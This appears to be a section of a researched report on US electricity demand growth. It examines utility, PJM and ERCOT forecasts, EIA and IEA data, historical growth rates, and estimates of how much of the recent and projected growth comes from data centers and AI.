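Some forecasts also understate growth. The western utility PacifiCorp leaves new data centers out of its forecast because it expects them to supply their own power. Their electricity use would still count toward data centers' share of US demand growth, but the 166 GW doesn't include it.

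### PJM and Texas

PJM prepares its own regional forecast and considers adjustments that utilities request for large new customers. In 2025 it forecast that the summer peak would rise by 30 GW, to 184 GW in 2030. In January 2026 it lowered its forecast for the summer 2027 peak from about 164 GW to 160 GW, a cut of just over 2%.

That cut is weak evidence about 2030. In September 2025, PJM was considering adjustments that could have added up to 27 GW to its 2030 forecast. PJM expects the largest increase from 2026 to 2030 in Dominion's zone in Virginia, mainly because of data centers, according to Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*.

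ERCOT's forecasts have changed far more.

| ERCOT figure | GW |
|---|---|
| Record peak, July 2026 | 91 |
| Peak in 2030, forecast filed in 2024 | 90 |
| Peak in 2030, forecast filed in 2025, after a discount | 139 |
| Peak in 2029, preliminary forecast of April 2026 | 278 |
| Peak in 2032, preliminary forecast of April 2026 | 368 |
| Peak in 2032, given to state senators in July 2026 | about 175 |

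ERCOT had already cut 62 GW from its utilities' submissions to reach the 139 GW. Industry, hydrogen, oil and gas account for 18 GW of the remaining 53 GW of growth to 2030, which leaves at most 35 GW, or about two-thirds, for data centers. When Texas regulators discussed the discount in June 2025, Commissioner Hjaltman complained, "I don't know what math ERCOT is working with", S&P Global reported.

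ERCOT produced its preliminary forecast in 2026 under a new state-mandated process, which required it to rely on what utilities reported about their medium and large customers, including signed contracts and letters from company officers. On the day of publication, ERCOT (2026) warned that it expected actual growth to be lower. Data centers made up more than 235 GW of the 368 GW forecast, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*. Nearly all of this data center demand would be new, so data centers would account for more than 80% of growth above the 2026 record.

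This forecast did poorly in an early test. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026), a guide from the environmental group, notes that the forecast had demand reaching up to 112 GW in 2026, and that ERCOT had already replaced that figure with a range of 90 to 98 GW. The record in July, three months after the forecast was published, was 91 GW, which was about 20 GW below the unadjusted figure and within the adjusted range.

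In *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), the grid operator ERCOT gave regulators two ways to reduce the rest of the forecast. They could scale it by the share of earlier computing projects that had opened on schedule, or count only projects that qualified under Batch Zero, a new process that studies large connection requests together. On June 18 the Public Utility Commission of Texas chose Batch Zero. ERCOT says the adjusted forecast will use the "base load" group, made up of mature projects that need no further study.

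That filter is strict for a queue of this size, but it tests whether a project has completed its paperwork, not how much power it will eventually use. A realization rate would have measured past performance directly, though from a short record.

By late July, about 205 GW of requests were eligible for Batch Zero, including those that still needed study. A chart in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) appears to put 65 GW of these requests in the base load group and show another 25 GW as undecided. Adding 65 to 90 GW to the 2026 record gives 156 to 181 GW. This range is roughly consistent with the 175 GW for 2032 that ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, gave state senators, as reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026).

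Governor Greg Abbott interrupted the process on August 3 by calling for a halt to new data center connections until officials had answered questions about data centers' use of energy, water and public money. ERCOT issued conditional Batch Zero classifications a month later and aimed to file its audit of the projects by December 10. It warned that the audit could also delay the long-term forecast.

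Outside estimates for Texas can be too low. S&P Global (2026) projects that data center demand in ERCOT's region will rise from 4 GW in 2026 to as much as 8 GW in 2030. That is at most 4 GW of growth, less than the 6.6 GW planned at the 17 sites awaiting final approval.

### Why planners prefer to forecast too much

Planners who underestimate demand risk shortages that can't be fixed quickly. A large data center may take only one or two years to build, while a new power plant takes about five years from its connection request to its first commercial power, and a large transmission line takes six to ten. If planners waited until each data center was certain to be built, the grid capacity for those that opened would arrive years late. The consulting firm ICF already sees no spare capacity in PJM or ERCOT for growth after 2027, according to *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by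 2030* (Howland, 2026).

Planners can also point out that their recent forecasts were too low. In 2022, utilities expected national peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025. Wilson and colleagues put the growth at 25 GW, although their 2025 figure is a forecast made that year, not a measured peak. The comparison also covers a period before most of the current requests arrived, so it is only weak evidence that today's much larger forecasts will prove too low.

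If a utility builds for data centers that never open, its other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity. Many utilities now make developers bear more of that risk. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, requires large new customers to sign contracts for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Such terms make it expensive to request power for a speculative site, so the requests should become a better guide to future demand.

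## Is AI starting a new era of rising electricity demand?

US electricity demand is growing again after about 15 nearly flat years, and data centers account for about half of the recent growth. AI's share is smaller, probably between 14% and 28% in 2025. Demand is growing faster than in the 2010s but more slowly than in most of the twentieth century.

### Growth in 2025

World electricity demand rose by about 800 TWh, or 3%, in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Data centers' use rose by 17%, or about 70 TWh, which was about 9% of the growth. That share is in line with the IEA's projection of just under 10% for the years to 2030. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that data centers are not among the three largest drivers of rising world demand. The IEA's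 2025 data are consistent with this, since industry, household appliances and other commercial buildings accounted for most of the growth.

Data centers' share of global demand growth should stay about the same through 2027. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. If data centers add 92 TWh a year, the average pace in the IEA's Base Case, they will again account for about 9% of that growth.

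US electricity demand grew by 2% in 2025, after growing by 2.8% in 2024. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, the 2025 rate was more than three times the average of the previous decade, and data centers accounted for around half of the increase.

### Why the US share is an estimate

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, measures US electricity sales. Its *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) shows that sales rose by 83 TWh in 2025. The IEA uses a model to estimate US data center use, which rose by 41 TWh, from 183 to 224 TWh. That is about half of the increase in sales.

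The 41 TWh increase is estimated rather than metered. Berkeley Lab's growth rates imply nearly the same increase, 42 TWh, but this is only weak confirmation because both estimates use data on equipment shipments.

EIA has no separate category for data centers. In its monthly figures, it counts most of them in the commercial sector, along with offices, shops and hospitals. Some may be in the industrial sector instead, because some utilities classify customers by how much power they use.

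| Sector | 2025, change from 2024 | First half of 2026, change from a year earlier | September forecast, 2026 | September forecast, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | +42.5 TWh (2.9%) | +23.7 TWh (3.3%) | +3.3% | +2.7% |
| Industrial | +7.6 TWh (0.7%) | +4.3 TWh (0.8%) | +1.6% | +2.6% |
| Residential | +32.1 TWh (2.2%) | −4.2 TWh (−0.6%) | about +0.8% | about +0.4% |
| All sectors | +82.6 TWh (2.1%) | +23.7 TWh (1.2%) | +1.9% | +1.8% |

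The changes are calculated from EIA's sales data, which are still preliminary for 2025 and 2026. The residential forecasts are the total minus the other sectors.

If data centers added 41 TWh to commercial sales in 2025, all other commercial buildings added only about 1.5 TWh, even though the winter was cold. That is possible, but some of the data centers' growth may be counted in the industrial figures, or the IEA's estimate may be a little high.

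In the first half of 2026, commercial customers accounted for nearly all of the net growth because homes used less electricity than a year earlier. January alone accounted for that fall, with residential sales 7 TWh lower than in January 2025. Over the twelve months to June 2026, total sales rose by only 52 TWh. If data centers again added 41 TWh, their share of growth would be 78% instead of 50%, even though they were growing no faster. A single year's share depends too much on the weather to show a trend.

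EIA's estimate of data center electricity use seems to be lower than the IEA's. In its 2026 long-term outlook, EIA estimates that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, or about 105 TWh. Adding 40% for cooling and other overhead gives about 150 TWh, a third less than the IEA's 224 TWh. Counting storage and network equipment would close some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

A direct survey of data centers would help settle the matter. In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data center. The pilots also cover power that data centers generate on site, which the sales figures leave out. The following month, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced that EIA intended to develop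 a mandatory survey, but EIA plans a second round of pilots in at least three more states first.

### The outlook for 2026 and 2027

The September edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts US electricity sales of 4,135 TWh in 2026 and 4,211 TWh in 2027. Commercial customers account for 63% of the growth in 2026 and 56% in 2027. Those percentages are a rough ceiling on data centers' share, unless other commercial demand falls or utilities classify many data centers as industrial. Factories account for 22% of the growth in 2026 and 36% in 2027.

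The forecasts for individual years have changed a lot, but the total over two years has stayed at about 4%. In January, EIA (2026) expected demand to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027. By October the figures were 2.2% and 1.6%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Sales grew by only 1.2% in the first half of 2026, so they would have to grow by about 3% in the second half to match the October forecast.

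Weather accounts for part of that. In November, EIA forecast that power-sector generation would rise by 2.7% in 2026, citing a hot summer and commercial demand. It forecast a rise of only 1.2% in 2027, when it expects a milder summer.

Politics also affects expected demand. After Governor Abbott called for a halt to new data center connections in Texas, EIA cut its 2027 forecast for Texas and its neighboring states from 829 TWh in its August outlook to 790 TWh in September. The 39 TWh cut equals half the growth EIA now expects for the whole country that year.

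### Comparison with earlier decades

Growth of 2% a year would have been low for most of the period since the Second World War.

| Period | Growth in US electricity demand per year |
|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 9.8% |
| 1960s and 1970s | often more than 5% |
| 1980s and 1990s | 2% to 3% |
| 2000s | 0.7% |
| 2018–2023 | about zero |
| 2023–2025 | 2.3% |
| 2025–2027, EIA's September forecast | 1.9% |
| 2025–2030, implied by utilities' filings | 5.7% |

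The figures for the 1950s and the 2000s come from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012), and the figures for the decades in between come from a later EIA article. The rates for 2018–2023 and 2023–2025 are calculated from sales.

The 5.7% rate would return the country's demand growth to its 1960s pace. Nothing in the record so far suggests such a return. The filings imply that annual demand would rise by 1,394 TWh between 2025 and 2030. If it rises by about 90 TWh in 2026, in line with EIA's October forecast, it would have to rise by more than 320 TWh a year over the remaining four years, about four times the increase in 2025.

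Percentages make recent growth look small, though, because the grid is much larger than it was. Ritchie, in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, calculates that growth rates of 8% to 10% in the 1950s and 1960s added only about 40 TWh a year. The increase in 2025 was 83 TWh, about twice that. It also exceeded the average growth in generation between 1960 and 2007, which was 72 TWh a year according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Alarm check* (2026). Ritchie concludes that present growth has precedents whether measured in percentages or in TWh. But if demand grew by 3.5% a year through the 2030s, as McKinsey has projected, the country would have to add 150 to 250 TWh every year, which it has never done for long.

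### The case for a new era

US electricity demand is growing again after a flat period. Sales were almost the same in 2023 as in 2018, but have since risen by about 184 TWh. EIA's January forecast showed demand rising for four years in a row through 2027, which would be the first such run since 2007. Hot summers and cold winters alone don't explain the growth, because commercial sales have kept rising by about 3% a year while residential sales have gone up and down.

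Developers are already building many of the data centers in the forecasts, so much of the growth over the next two or three years doesn't depend on projects that are still only planned. According to an IEA presentation from June 2026, five technology companies now spend more on capital investment, mostly for data centers, than the world invests in producing oil and gas.

The third argument is that efficiency has not kept up with the growth in computing. Enlit, a trade publication covering the IEA's April report, says the energy used per AI task is falling by a factor of ten or more each year. Even so, electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell by 90% that year, the number of tasks must have grown about fifteenfold. This is only an illustration, because these data centers also train models and the tasks are changing. IEA's *Data centre electricity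 use surged in 2025* points to both more people using AI and more energy-intensive uses.

The year 2025 provided a fairly clear test of whether more efficient AI would stop the growth in data centers' electricity use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model reported to be far cheaper to build and run than its rivals. In a note added to *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) took this as a sign that better software and training methods could make AI's future electricity use substantially lower than previously expected. Data centers' use still rose by 17% that year, though it might have risen faster without such improvements.

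### The case against

People have predicted an electricity boom from computing before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of US electricity within a decade. Mills estimated that the internet already used 8%. Jonathan Koomey, then at Berkeley Lab, and his colleagues checked his calculation and found the estimate about eight times too high.

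The forecast was badly wrong. Koomey (2026) estimates in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* that US data centers used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2020, and that all computing worldwide, including personal devices and networks, used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024. He warns that analysts have for decades tended to overestimate how much energy information technology uses.

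The precedent is a good reason to distrust the highest forecasts, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth of the last two years. Mills was wrong about how much electricity the internet was using at the time. Estimates for US data centers in 2025 also disagree, but the highest is about 1.6 times the lowest, compared with eight times then. National electricity sales are now rising, as they would have to be if the recent estimates were roughly right.

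The 2010s are a better precedent for the skeptics. According to Koomey and colleagues, data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide. The industry then focused on efficiency, growth slowed, and electricity use rose little from 2010 to 2018. They see the early AI boom as a similar first stage, when companies bought whatever equipment they could get and gave efficiency lower priority.

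Whether that can happen again depends on how fast computing grows. Koomey and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of computers at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000, and about every 2.6 years after that. At the slower rate, electricity use stays flat only if computing grows by no more than about 30% a year, and AI is growing much faster. Specialized chips and better software still leave a lot of room for improvement. Koomey and colleagues cite matrix multiplication, where such techniques could improve performance by a factor of 60,000. But they acknowledge that AI developers have so far used efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of to reduce electricity use.

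The chipmaker Nvidia paid for their report, and Koomey has also received funding from Amazon and Microsoft. These companies benefit if people believe that data centers are not a national problem, but most of the report's figures come from public data that anyone can check.

Some of its conclusions are now dated. It found no evidence of explosive national growth, but its data ended in 2023, the last year before demand picked up. It also found that, even under a very high projection, data centers would account for only 25% of growth from 2020 to 2030. That projection put them at about 8% of US electricity use in 2030, below the 9% in the lowest of EPRI's 2026 scenarios. Its estimate of growth from other sources came from a scenario of rapid electrification that predated the boom. Koomey has since found that US electricity use, with rooftop solar included, grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025.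 He calls this growth "moderate" in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* and adds that one or two years don't make a trend.

In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) also stresses that the growth is local. Of the four large Ohio utility areas he compared, only AEP Ohio has had significant growth in recent years. A utility in Northern Virginia may well be in a new era of rising demand while most of the country is not.

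Shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections can delay growth, but they don't remove the demand behind it. That demand could disappear if AI doesn't earn enough to justify the spending. Companies could then cut their orders within a year or two, leaving utilities with forecasts based on data centers that nobody wants to build.

### Growth from other sources

Some analysts agree that electricity demand is beginning a long rise but think AI's role in it is overstated. The Climate Leadership Council, a policy group, projects that US electricity demand will be 59% higher in 2050 than in 2022.

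| Source of growth, 2022–2050 | Added demand |
|---|---|
| Data centers | 752 TWh |
| Homes and other commercial buildings | 595 TWh |
| Electric vehicles | 519 TWh |
| Industry | 445 TWh |

Data centers account for a little under a third of the total, and everything else adds 1,559 TWh. The group projected data center demand by extending an older government projection, which stopped at 2028, and assuming that growth slows as the market matures. For electric vehicles, it assumed about 97 million on US roads by 2050.

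Data centers could still make up nearly half of growth to 2030, because their growth comes early. If growth from the other sources were spread evenly over 28 years, they would add about 56 TWh a year, or 334 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Data centers' share of growth over those six years would then be 42% using the IEA's forecast that they add 240 TWh, or 58% using Berkeley Lab's 457 TWh.

The other sources have not grown at that pace yet. Between 2022 and 2025, commercial customers accounted for 78% of the growth in US electricity sales. Homes, factories and transport together added only 28 TWh in those three years. Even if half of the commercial growth had nothing to do with data centers, sources other than data centers would have added about 27 TWh a year, half of what the projection requires. The broad rise in demand is therefore still mostly a forecast. Electric vehicles and new factories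 may still deliver the rest, and EIA expects industrial demand to grow faster in 2027.

### AI's share of the growth

No official statistics separate AI from the other computing in data centers, so its share of demand growth has to be estimated.

EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15% to 25% of US data centers' current electricity use. The IEA puts their total use at 224 TWh for 2025, so AI's share would be 34 to 56 TWh. If AI's use grew by 50% during the year, as it did at AI-focused data centers worldwide, a third of its 2025 use was new. That third would be 11 to 19 TWh, or 14% to 23% of the growth in US electricity demand. If EPRI's percentages describe 2024 instead, AI's share of the growth would be 17% to 28%. The 50% growth rate is the weakest assumption, because it is a global figure and a lot of AI also runs in ordinary data centers.

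AI's share should be higher over the rest of the decade, because most new servers are for AI. The estimates below are all calculated and cover 2024 to 2030.

| Basis | AI's share of data center growth | Data centers' share of US demand growth | AI's share of US demand growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, accelerated servers only | just under 50% | 48% | about 23% |
| IEA, with a proportional part of cooling and other equipment | about 70% | 48% | about 34% |
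| Berkeley Lab, with its own figure for other growth | about 70% | 33% | about 23% |
| Berkeley Lab, with the IEA's figure for other growth | about 70% | 64% | about 45% |

In the IEA's worldwide projection, accelerated servers add more than twice as much electricity demand as conventional ones. If cooling, storage and other equipment are divided in the same proportion, AI's share of the growth rises from just under half to about 70%. The Berkeley Lab rows use EPRI's range for AI's current share and Berkeley Lab's projection that AI servers will use 55% of US data centers' electricity in 2030, before cooling.

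How cooling is treated changes data centers' estimated share of electricity demand growth by about 11 percentage points. The choice of forecast for demand outside data centers changes it by twice as much, from 23% to 45% in the Berkeley Lab result.

The IEA's split between AI and other computing is also a world average. The United States has an unusually large share of the world's AI data centers, so the true US figure is probably higher than the first two rows show. On the other hand, accelerated servers do some work that isn't AI, and AI may replace some conventional computing that would have used electricity too.
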